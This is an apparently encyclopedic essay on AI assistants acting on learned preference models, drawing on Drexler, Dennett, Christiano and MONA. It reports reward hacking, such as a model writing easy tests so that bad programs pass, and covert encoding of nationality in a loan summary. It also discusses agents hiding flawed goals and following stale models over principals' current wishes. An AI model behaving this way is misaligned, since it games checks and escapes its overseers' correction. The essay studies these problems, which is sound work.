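# Learned models of a person's preferences as a substitute for explicit instructions to AI

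## Human direction of AI services and the proposal to infer it

Ordinary software acts on commands. For example, a person pastes German text into a translation program and presses a button to get an English version. A system can also infer what a person wants from their past choices, messages, ratings or habits, and act before any command arrives. Shops and video sites have long chosen what to show people this way. An assistant that can read mail, fill in forms and spend money can do much more with the same kind of inference.

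The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts. The word comes from economics, where an employer (the principal) needs an employee (the agent) to act in the employer's interest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the comparison with economics in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, but warns that in AI "agent" means anything that perceives and acts, whether or not it acts for somebody else. *Explicit direction* is any goal, instruction or approval that the principal states. A *preference model* is any stored representation that a system uses to predict what the principal wants, such as numerical weights in a neural network, a function that scores outcomes, or a page of written notes. An *inferred goal* is one that the system pursues because its preference model predicts that the principal wants it, and not because the principal asked for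 it.

Suppose Rob is a software assistant with access to Alice's calendar, mail and payment card. Alice has a conference coming up in another city, and Rob can book her a hotel. If she asks Rob for a room, she has given explicit direction. Rob's notes on her earlier trips (quiet rooms, no long taxi rides, a complaint about a hotel without a desk) are a preference model. If Rob books a room without being asked, because the notes and the calendar suggest that she would want one, Rob has acted on an inferred goal.

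### Comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task with bounded time and resources, and that together come to cover everything people can do. Much of the earlier writing about advanced AI instead pictured a single system pursuing one goal across the whole world. K. Eric Drexler's favourite example of a service is translation. A superb translator would need to know history, chemistry and a lot about human motives, but its job ends when it produces the text, and making plans about the wider world would only waste its computing time.

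Services can be combined to do larger jobs. In Drexler's sketch of an engineering design system, one component converses with the client, another turns the conversation into technical specifications, and a third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. Developing new services is itself a service, so the range of services can grow to meet unforeseen demands. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that for this reason the word "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

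From this Drexler concludes that "AGI agents offer no compelling value". By an AGI agent he means a single system that modifies itself and is likely to pursue its own goals in the world. He argues that people value AI for the tasks it does, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient, and that no single task needs every competence at once. Meeting open-ended demand requires a general ability to add competences, which a development service has. Services could deliver whatever an AGI agent could, in parts that people can test separately and check against rivals. This is a claim about incentives, and Drexler still expects somebody to build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it. He also accepts agents in the everyday sense, such as a self-driving car, which has a bounded job.

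Other researchers doubt that a collection of narrow services could match a general system. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, holds that general-purpose AI would be worth far more than a collection of narrow systems, because it could run a whole project without many specialists and subcontractors. This contradicts Drexler less than it seems to, because his collection includes services that coordinate the others and create new ones. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, written after several conversations with Drexler, raises a stronger doubt about whether the work can be divided among services at all. He gives his own post as an example. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would have shared that job. The development of large language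 models has since supported Ngo on this point, as one trained network now translates, writes code and answers medical questions.

The number of networks doing the work makes little difference to where the goals come from, though. In the services picture, people supply them. In Drexler's talk, the user answers the question "What do you want to do?" with a task that has limits on it. But the picture includes inference from the start, since Drexler lists inferred preferences, along with human requests and feedback from use, as ways for a developer to learn the purpose of a new service.

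### What people do while the machines work

Drexler distinguishes three ways people can take part in automated research and development. *Participation* means that people act inside the process, which may have to wait for them. *Guidance* means that they set objectives and assess results. *Monitoring* means that they watch things such as information flows, resource use and what the products can do, so that they can step in if something looks unsafe. He argues that because guidance and monitoring can happen outside the process, people could keep both roles while giving up participation to let basic AI research run at machine speed.

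He draws this distinction only for basic research. He sets aside applications that act directly on the world, remarking that many of them will need extensive human involvement. Applying the three roles to an assistant like Rob therefore takes them beyond their original scope, and guidance fits poorly there. In a research programme, one human judgement about what is worth finding can steer a very large number of automated experiments, but each errand has its own objective. If Alice has to state every objective and review every result, her guidance is back inside the loop and Rob has to wait for it.

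The main objection to a system that acts only on explicit direction is that people have little time to specify what they want and approve what they get, so much of the system's value goes unused while it waits for them. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the limit this places on speed. If the human step takes a share *h* of the total time, and machines speed up everything else by a factor *s*, the whole process runs 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times as fast, which never exceeds 1/*h* however large *s* becomes. The essayist Gwern applies the rule to oversight in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where a person who accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions limits any speed-up to a factor of two. As the machines get faster, the human step makes up more of the remaining delay. Russell expects human attention to become relatively more expensive, along with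 land, in a world where AI makes most other things plentiful.

The objection has some precedent in "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the people mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Ngo expects the same in business, where a company will have no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it.

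These cases only weakly support inferring goals, because in each one somebody has already fixed the goal. A chess program plays to win and a trading program trades for profit. Ngo supposes that the company without a chief executive might run on an instruction like "maximise shareholder value". Each goal can be expressed in one short statement, so the system can keep pursuing it without the person. Gwern comes nearer to Alice's situation with the remark that people do not want good directions from a map program, they want to be at their destination without driving. But even that traveller has named the destination. The chess and trading cases show strong pressure to take people out of the *execution* of a goal. Having a system work out the goal for itself requires a further premise, that it can predict what the principal would have said well enough that skipping the question is worth the mistakes.

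Drexler proposes two ways to limit the demands on people's attention. The first is for AI systems to offer a menu of options. He grants that machines will take over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence and fast trading, but argues that strategy unfolds slowly and that a system able to make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options. A leader in a hurry can scan the list and choose by instinct. Drexler said in the talk that people at the top will want this arrangement because they do not wish to give up power and "they don't want a system guessing what they want". The second is to limit how often systems ask questions. A system should consult a person when it predicts that people would care about the matter and is unsure whether they would approve. It should also learn from the answers of many users together, so that each user is asked fewer questions.

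A menu seems a good answer for a general or a chief executive. Alice, though, faces many small choices, few of them worth a meeting, and a menu for each would bring back the burden she wanted to shed. Rationing the questions suits her better. Pooled answers will help up to a point, but what other travellers like is only a first guess about her. Rationing itself depends on a preference model, because something has to predict which questions she would care about. Anyone who answers the objection this way has therefore already accepted a preference model, and the remaining question is how much it may decide.

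Of Drexler's three human roles, a preference model would replace only guidance. It does not replace participation, because other software does the work of searching for rooms and paying for them. It can help with monitoring, and Drexler proposes using models of human concerns to focus scarce human attention on the parts of a plan that matter. But it is a poor substitute for a human monitor. If Rob's model is wrong about Alice, a monitor that consults the same model will repeat the error and let the booking through, so someone with separate access to what Alice wants, usually Alice herself, has to keep checking.

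### Interpreting, filtering and originating

A preference model can take over a small part of guidance or nearly all of it.

The most modest use is *interpreting a request*. Alice writes, "Book me a hotel for the conference." She has set the objective but left out the price, the distance from the venue, and whether she might need to cancel. Rob fills these in from its model of her, or asks her about the one or two points the model can't settle. Some of this would be necessary even if Alice had unlimited time because, as Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, and they cannot always put into words what they value. Human secretaries fill in such details daily, and nobody worries about whose goals they serve. When Rob gets a detail wrong, Alice can compare the booking with her request and see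 the mistake.

*Filtering proposals* gives the model more influence over the outcome. Rob, or a separate travel service, draws up a long list of possible bookings, and the preference model removes the ones it predicts Alice would reject. Drexler assigns this kind of task to approval models, which predict whether people would approve of an action or outcome. He suggests that in engineering design they could exclude options with predictable and seriously harmful side effects. Alice still chooses, but only from the remaining options, and the model may have removed one that fitted her request. She will have trouble noticing this. If Rob's notes wrongly record that she dislikes small hotels, she won't see the small hotel across the street from the venue, or any sign that it was removed from the list.

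In *originating tasks*, both the objective and the details come from the model. Alice has said nothing about a hotel, but Rob finds the conference invitation in her mail, sees no hotel booking in her calendar for those nights, predicts that she would want a room, and books one. If he is wrong, she will at least see the charge on her card statement, though by then she may not be able to get the money back.

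Much depends on whether Rob books a room or only proposes one. If Rob writes to Alice, "You have no room for the conference, shall I book this one?", and she says yes, her approval is explicit direction to book the room, even though the idea came from the model. Drexler's talk draws a similar boundary. He imagines a service that gets to know a person in detail, including what that person is "assumed to want", and carries out plans on their behalf, but it should offer options before taking important actions that have a lot of impact. That appears to leave small things to the service's discretion, and a hotel room may well count as small. It also leaves open who decides what is small. If the preference model decides that too, it controls how often Alice is consulted.

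Suppose Rob books the room without being asked, then handles later trips the same way, using a model of Alice that lasts for years. Does a system that acts on such a model still serve goals given to it from outside, or does the model amount to goals of its own? Rob arguably still works for Alice, since every goal it acts on is a prediction about what she wants. But Rob could also be described as having its own goals, which guide what it does while she is silent and resemble hers as long as the model is accurate.

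## When a goal is given from outside and when it is the system's own

People who study AI disagree about when a system has a goal of its own, partly because some judge a goal by where it came from and others by what it makes the system do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, covered the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. One respondent attributed such harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another imagined a system that writes itself a checklist while migrating a database and does thousands of dollars of damage by carrying out one of the items. This respondent considered that item "still an AI goal", even though it serves a larger human one.

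### Four tests and four cases

There are at least four tests of whether a goal is the system's own. The first is *origin*, which a goal passes if nobody outside the system supplied it. The second is *persistence*, which a goal passes if it governs what the system does while nobody is giving instructions. The third is *answerability*, which depends on whether the goal changes when the principal objects or has a change of mind. If it changes accordingly, it still seems to belong to the principal, and if it doesn't, it looks like the system's. The fourth is *defence*, which depends on whether the system acts to keep the goal, for instance by arguing for it or blocking an attempt to change it.

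Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and goes to bed. The goal came from her, but it controls the boiler all night without her. She can control the goal only in a narrow way, because turning the dial changes it at once but merely wanting a cooler room does not. The thermostat counteracts an open window to maintain the temperature, but it doesn't defend the goal itself, since it does nothing to stop someone from turning the dial.

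The nearest human equivalent of Rob's notes on Alice is a butler's notebook of his employer's tastes, built up over years of seeing what comes back to the kitchen uneaten. The employer never dictated any of it and may not know it exists. Its origin is mixed, since the tastes are the employer's but the butler drew the conclusion "kippers on Fridays". The butler uses the notebook to decide what to serve for breakfast when nobody gives orders. When the employer says he is tired of kippers, the butler crosses them out without arguing.

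An engineer joins a firm that makes durable tools, and after twenty years she cares about durability as much as the founder did. New owners buy the firm and switch to making cheaper tools. She argues, stalls, and finally leaves to make durable tools elsewhere. Her goal came from the firm, but most people would by now call it her own.

A woman leaves her house to her nephew in her will. After she dies, her children object, and her executor goes to court to uphold the will. He is defending a goal that she set and can no longer change, but we wouldn't conclude from this that he himself wants the nephew to have the house.

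Even the thermostat is persistent, so persistence doesn't separate these cases. The executor and the engineer both defend their goals, but only the engineer has made the goal her own. They differ in how they would have behaved if the source of the goal had been different. The executor would have fought just as hard for a will that favoured the children. If the founder's diaries showed that he had never cared about durability, the engineer would be disappointed in him and go on making durable tools.

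### Derived and original purposes

Philosophers have long argued about where goals come from as part of a debate about *intentionality*, the property that thoughts, sentences and maps have of being about something. Many of them hold that a map is about Paris only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived* from the *original* intentionality of its users. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) show how this view applies to machines. One example is a computer that answers questions using the contents of an encyclopedia. It is a tool whose only goal is the "artificial and derived" one of answering correctly, even if a naive user might think a person was replying. A chess computer has the livelier goal of beating its opponent, but on this view that goal also comes from people.

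If this is right, a preference model can't contain goals of its own, however the system behaves. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend a similar idea about language models, whose new sentences may inherit their meaning from the human text used in training. They also see a difficulty for this idea in cases where a model seems to refer to something new. Rob's notes could raise the same difficulty, because Rob might group Alice's trips into a category that no one has ever put into words, and it is hard to say whose meaning that entry would inherit.

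Dennett and Haugeland describe the distinction in order to reject it. Their example is a vending machine built to accept American quarters. A coin of the right size and weight puts the machine into a state that its owners take to mean somebody has inserted a quarter. A metal slug can produce the same state, which counts as a mistake. In Panama, some quarter-balboas are physically so like quarters that a standard machine can't tell them apart. If the machine is shipped there and a drinks company picks it for its ability to detect balboas, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

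Most believers in original intentionality accept this about a vending machine. Dennett, controversially, says the same of people. He argues that a shopping list in someone's head has the same status as one on paper, and that neither has any meaning beyond its role in guiding the shopping. He holds that natural selection designed people as people design machines, so human purposes are derived too. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, objects that this requires too much of natural selection. For human intentionality to be derived in the way a computer's is, selection would have to help explain why human minds have it. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober has argued that selection only eliminates, so it explains why the losers vanished, while mutation and inheritance explain the traits of the survivors. Others, whom Nanay also discusses, reply that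 selection over many generations can do more than eliminate.

The engineer's case holds whichever side of this dispute is right. Her love of durable tools came from an employer and is still her own, so an outside origin doesn't by itself show that a goal isn't one's own. Origin does affect how people feel about their goals. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) reports an experiment in which goals written by a language model scored higher on a standard measure of quality, but people felt more committed to goals they had written themselves and followed through on them far more over the next two weeks. This effect matters little for software, because Rob can book a hotel without feeling ownership of the goal.

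The vending machine example suggests that a preference model is right or wrong by the standard of the person it is meant to serve. If Rob's notes were copied into an assistant for Alice's colleague Ben, who likes noisy hotels with a good bar, some correct entries would become errors even though the file had not changed. This is a reason to say that the goals recorded in the notes belong to Alice.

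People's intentions for an artifact are not conclusive, because what they meant it to do may differ from what it does. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argues that an inventor has no final say over what an invention is for, and that a current user's intentions don't settle it either. He applies this to robots, whose designs may change in response to their surroundings in ways their makers did not foresee and can no longer decipher. Asking the makers what an internal state is for will then give some evidence, but looking at what the state does now may give a better answer.

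### Predicting a system from its goals

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one works this out from the system's material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the system will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, because having them is just being predictable in this way.

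One objection to predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires is that the method works for everything. A lectern's stillness could be explained by saying that it "wants" to be at the centre of the civilised world and "believes" that it is already there. Dennett answers that this adds nothing to what everybody could already predict about lecterns. A thermostat barely qualifies as having beliefs. The same device, connected differently, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states concern heat. But if it could also see occupants shivering, hear their complaints, use some knowledge of geography, and shop around for boiler fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs. With enough such additions, Dennett says, it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it controls.

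Rob reads mail, compares prices and knows about taxis, so the case for attributing goals to it is much stronger than for a thermostat. It is harder to say which goals it has. Suppose Rob never books small hotels for Alice. Perhaps it wants her to have a room she likes and believes she dislikes small hotels, or perhaps it simply wants to keep her out of them. Both interpretations predict the same bookings, and Dennett accepts that when two interpretations predict equally well, there may be no further fact about which is right. But the predictions differ once Alice tells Rob that she likes small hotels. If Rob was mistaken about her tastes, its next booking should change, but if it wanted to keep her out of small hotels, what she said gives it no reason to change.

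*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target state or rankings of possible states. A ranking of hotels in Rob's files could be either. It is a belief if Rob uses it as evidence about how Alice ranks hotels, and a desire if Rob's actions aim at whichever hotel ranks highest.

Some philosophers would not go this far. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that accounts of this kind establish at most an "as-if" agency, and that real intentionality needs separate evidence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models lack the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. Anyone who takes this view can say that Rob has no goals of its own, because it has no goals in the full sense. But something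 is still keeping Alice out of small hotels, and she needs to know whether telling Rob will help. This section therefore uses "own" in a weaker sense, in which a goal is the system's own if what determines it is stored in the system and the principal can't change it just by expressing a different wish.

### A causal test of what a system is after

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea of acting for a reason into an experiment. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

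In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it will head left.

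The experiment can also show what the mouse values for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about position only as a means. It will still adapt to changes in how it can get cheese, even though nothing further depends on the cheese. As a further check, this adaptation should disappear when the mouse's choices have no effects at all. If it doesn't, the mouse is changing its behaviour for some reason other than the result.

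A thermostat on its own does not count as an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process does count, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way, since the training process adapts but the finished policy, once frozen, generally does not. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

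By this standard, a script that books whichever hotel is at the top of Alice's list is not an agent. If the travel site changed its "book" button so that it cancelled rooms, the script would keep pressing it. An assistant built on a current language model could read the cancellation notice and find another way to book, even with frozen weights. That makes Rob an agent, at least for getting rooms.

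It takes another experiment to tell whether Rob is trying to book a room that Alice will like or only one that scores well on its notes. Alice's *current wishes* are what she wants now, including wishes that Rob hasn't yet learned. Suppose she comes to prefer small hotels and Rob has ample evidence of this, but its notes don't change. If Rob's bookings follow the evidence, it is trying to satisfy her. If they change only when somebody edits the notes, it is trying to get a high score. Rob is then working from a *stored copy*, a preference model that guides action without being checked against current wishes.

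Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar system, a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. One of them, Tom Everitt, had proposed this design with co-authors in 2021 to remove the system's incentive to change users' opinions. In the causal diagram, the system pursues predicted clicks for their own sake. But if the user model is built from past clicks, as is common, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions, and through them the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues warn that such a system may therefore be influencing its users in a goal-directed way after all. The same dependence can connect a person to a system's goal. Alice has a causal influence on what Rob pursues only while somebody keeps refitting the model to her behaviour. If the refitting stops, Rob keeps the goal without her influence.

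The causal test cannot determine who *ought* to control the goal, and its result depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Rob and Alice's corrections together form a system that adapts to what she likes, but Rob alone, with a file that nobody checks, may adapt only to the file.

### The argument for "own goals"

The case for saying that a lasting preference model gives a system its own goals can now be stated in four premises.

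1. The stored model explains what the system does.
2. The model persists and governs action without current instruction.
3. The model can diverge from the principal's current wishes.
4. Where they diverge, the system follows the model.

Therefore the ends the system pursues are its own.

The argument relies on persistence and answerability, not on origin or defence. It doesn't need origin, for the reason the engineer gives us. Leaving out defence is also reasonable, because someone who enjoys coffee might do nothing to keep the taste for it, and the taste is still theirs. If Rob defended a goal, that wouldn't prove much about whether the goal was Rob's own. Kenton and colleagues also consider an agent whose actions a human can override. Such an agent will generally do worse at its objective if it ignores how the override works, whoever chose the objective. So even a system whose goal came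 entirely from its principal may plan around interference.

Premise 1 is less obvious than it looks. A file labelled "Alice's preferences" may have little effect on what Rob does if training gave Rob a general habit of booking large chains. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a system trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal, and according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), researchers still disagree about whether language models have drives and, if so, which ones. If the preferences are written notes, we can at least test their effect easily by editing an entry and seeing whether the bookings change. Premise 2 is easy to satisfy and proves little, as the thermostat example shows.

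The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which faces a serious objection. Someone who acts on a mistaken belief about what you want is still acting for you. A butler who serves kippers to a man who has stopped liking them without telling anyone is a good butler with out-of-date information. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines an AI as aligned with its operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who is trying their hardest but may fail. On this definition, a system can follow a wrong model of Alice's preferences, book her a dreadful hotel, and still have no goal except serving her.

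I think the objection succeeds only while the belief remains open to correction, since beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence. Dennett's rules for attributing beliefs assume that an agent comes to know the relevant facts it has encountered, unless something special explains its ignorance. An unread message from Alice would be such an explanation. But if Rob has read and acknowledged five messages saying that she likes small hotels, and then chooses another chain hotel, it takes a very elaborate explanation to make that choice a mistake about her wishes. The simpler explanation is that Rob's notes no longer function as a belief about Alice and have become Rob's own goal.

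One can dispute this too. A devoted butler who can't form new memories might consult the same old notebook every morning and serve kippers, forgetting any correction by the next day. He still serves his employer, and the evidence is that he takes the kippers away when told to, following the current wish over the notebook for that morning. If he refused because of what the notebook said, his devotion would have to be a private state with no effect on what he did. We might still believe that a person had such devotion, but there is no agreed way to find out whether software does.

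The executor raises a different difficulty, because all four premises can be true of him. Suppose the woman changed her mind about the house in her last week and told only the executor, without changing the will. If he follows the will against her latest wish, the goal is still not his own, because she made a formal will so that it would override any later reports of her wishes. He also has her explicit written direction, unlike a relative who must guess what an unconscious patient would choose. The notes in Rob's files usually lack this authority, because Alice did not write them and never agreed that they should overrule her.

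Premise 4 therefore has to be stronger. The system must follow its model even when it has good evidence that the principal now wants something else, and the principal must not have authorised it to do so. With that change, the argument supports its conclusion in the thin sense of "own", but it doesn't show that Rob has chosen its ends or would miss them. The stubborn butler's notebook lists kippers because his employer once liked them, and a company could equally have written the entry for its own reasons, but the employer can no longer stop the kippers by saying what he wants.

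Premises 3 and 4 are partly empirical. Any record can come to differ from the thing it records, so premise 3 is clearly possible, but finding out how far and how soon a real model strays from a real person takes an experiment. Premise 4 depends on how a particular system treats new evidence, which may vary with the form of the evidence. Rob might give way whenever Alice objects outright, yet ignore that she has begun booking small hotels for herself. Rob might also stop asking her anything once it expects to learn nothing more from her answers, a problem that AI safety researchers call fully updated deference. To test premise 4 on an assistant, an experimenter would have to give it a settled profile of someone, supply several kinds of contrary evidence, from a flat statement to a slow change of habit, and record at each step whether the assistant followed the person or the profile.

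## Models of human approval as one component of an AI service

A preference model has the most influence when it supplies the goal, as Rob's notes do when he books a room unasked. Drexler gives approval models a much smaller role. They only predict whether people in general, not Alice in particular, would approve of plans that a separate planner has produced. Whether such a model could ever come to supply goals depends mostly on how the rest of the system uses its predictions.

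### Training and using an approval model

Drexler starts from Russell's observation that most of what people have written describes somebody doing something and somebody else's opinion of it. News, court records, novels, advice columns, sitcoms and works of moral philosophy record millions of person-years of real and imagined actions and people's reactions to them. A developer would train a model on this material to predict whether people would approve or disapprove of a described action or event.

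The written record has gaps, because people seldom condemn things that nobody has thought of doing. Drexler suggests filling some of them by inviting the public to "fool the AI" with hard cases, then training the model on the ones it gets wrong. Someone might describe a travel assistant that gets its client a quiet night by reporting the people in the next room to the police, but this method finds only the errors that people can imagine.

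The predictions can serve mainly as *priors* about what a task involves and as constraints on actions and side-effects. Priors are starting assumptions that later evidence can override. For example, a developer building a travel service could learn from the model that people expect to be able to cancel. Constraints can be hard, ruling a plan out, or soft, counting against it. Nobody could list every side-effect of a plan, but a model of approval is also a model of what people regard as significant, so a system could use it to minimise the side-effects that matter to them. In engineering design, Drexler would also use these models to guide the questions a system asks its client, so that it doesn't skip something most people would care about.

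He points out that predicting approval of an event is different from predicting the event. The expected approval of an action *a* is the sum of P(*e* | *a*) × A(*e*) over the events *e* it might lead to, where P is the probability of each event and A is how much people would approve of it. The approval model supplies only A. Suppose Rob is considering a cheap room with no refunds. The model gives 0.9 to "cheap room, conference goes ahead" and 0.1 to "conference moves, money lost". With a 30% chance that the conference moves, expected approval is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If Rob's forecast leaves out the possibility of a move, the result is 0.9, even though the model's approval scores are correct.

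Drexler accepts that an approval model can therefore miss harm that nobody foresaw, but it can still catch a plan that is obviously harmful. He discusses a hypothetical system that sets out to cure cancer and kidnaps people for its experiments. Since the kidnapping is part of the plan, a model can predict that people would object without forecasting the plan's consequences.

People's approval also often rests on their own forecasts, which can be wrong. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot for products whose features only the chatbot could see. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. The researchers had trained one chatbot on simulated users' ratings of the conversation itself. Shoppers rated it 3.74 out of 5 before they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and 2.65 afterwards. They averaged −0.16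 on a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Shoppers rated a second chatbot, trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account, 3.69 before and 3.71 afterwards, and they averaged 0.43 on the same scale. An approval model trained on first reactions to the first chatbot could predict those reactions perfectly and still be wrong about what the shoppers would think once they knew what they had bought.

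Drexler's rule is to consult a person when they would probably care about a choice but their approval is uncertain. This relies on his expectation that an imperfect model of approval will contain a more reliable model of *concern*, meaning whether people would care at all. Suppose Rob could save Alice money by having her share a flat with a colleague. She would predictably have an opinion about this, but it is hard to predict which, so Rob should ask. Rob may be equally unsure whether she would approve of a green key card, but he needn't ask because she won't care. She would care about a room without a working lock, but Rob can confidently predict her disapproval and rule it out without asking. The rule fails when the model is confident and wrong, because Rob then won't ask when he should.

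### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano gives predicted approval a larger role in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital. He imagines an agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh seldom has to rate anything. Arthur uses predicted approval to choose actions, whereas Drexler uses it to check plans. Drexler suggests that general approval models could help an agent like Arthur interpret an overseer's ratings in unfamiliar situations.

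Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction*, on Arbital, compares Arthur with a goal-directed agent. The goal-directed agent has a function U that scores outcomes, which it may have learned from people, and picks the action it expects to lead to the highest U. Arthur instead maximises V(*a*), the extent to which Hugh would, on reflection, consider the action *a* good. To get U right, somebody may have to evaluate whole futures, including some very strange ones. V requires much less. For example, if one of two boxes contains a diamond, Hugh only needs to work out which box is the better bet given what Arthur knows, not which one holds the diamond.

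The two designs also respond differently to mistakes. An agent with the wrong U has a reason to hide the problem, since people who noticed it would stop the agent from achieving its goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. If Hugh would give shutting down the highest rating, Arthur shuts down, even if it expects to be more useful running. This makes Arthur answerable to Hugh, provided that V reflects the ratings Hugh would give now. If Arthur worked from an old file of Hugh's ratings, it would keep following them even after Hugh changed his mind.

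The drawback is that Arthur can't use ideas that Hugh wouldn't appreciate. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good. Christiano replies that the hypothetical Hugh can have hours to think, powerful computers and a staff of assistants, and can judge small steps in Arthur's search instead of its final move.

Hugh also has to rate carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting only 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by penalising caution only slightly, for example by always giving waiting at least 0.995.

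Another of his suggestions helps with the weakness in Drexler's rule. When the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur also asks when it only thinks it knows.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind test a descendant of this design. The method rewards a model for each step separately. The reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, but it does not depend on what then happens. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise total reward, taught it to write tests so easy that bad programs passed. The model trained with MONA received less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. The method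 has the drawback that Christiano expected, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced "Move 37", the move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. It also does not prevent single bad actions that the overseer likes, such as flattery.

In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. When the researchers based approval of the summary on the decision a frozen model then made, the trained model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. Information about outcomes did harm here but helped Liang's shoppers, probably because the outcome measures differed in quality. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a sound test of a purchase, but the loan data was designed to reward decisions based on nationality, which the overseer wanted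 to prevent.

### Vetoing plans and searching for the best one

Arthur takes the action with the *highest* expected rating. This relies much more heavily on an approval model than a veto does.

Suppose Rob's planner can generate any number of plans for Alice's trip. For nearly all of them, the true worth to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the approval model scores these plans correctly. But one plan in every 1,000 is worthless and the model scores it 100, perhaps because the hotel is a building site whose owner copied phrases from reviews of good hotels.

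First, Rob uses the model as a veto and discards every plan that scores below 60. About one in 400 of the remaining plans is worthless, and their average worth is about 80, up from 50 before the veto. These figures are the same whether the planner produced five plans or five thousand, as long as Alice or some unrelated rule picks among the remaining plans.

Then Rob uses the same model to rank plans. The planner generates *n* plans, and Rob books the one with the highest score. A worthless plan gets the highest score whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Otherwise Rob books the best of *n* sound plans, which is worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average. The expected worth of the booking is therefore 100 × *n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.999ⁿ.

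| Plans generated | Winner's average score | Chance the winner is worthless | Winner's average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 10 | 91 | 1% | 90 |
| 31 | 97 | 3% | 94 |
| 100 | 99 | 10% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 99% | 1 |

Searching through more plans helps up to 31 plans and then does increasing harm, while the score continues to look good. The model is equally accurate in every row, but its overestimates have high scores, so a search for high scores finds them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

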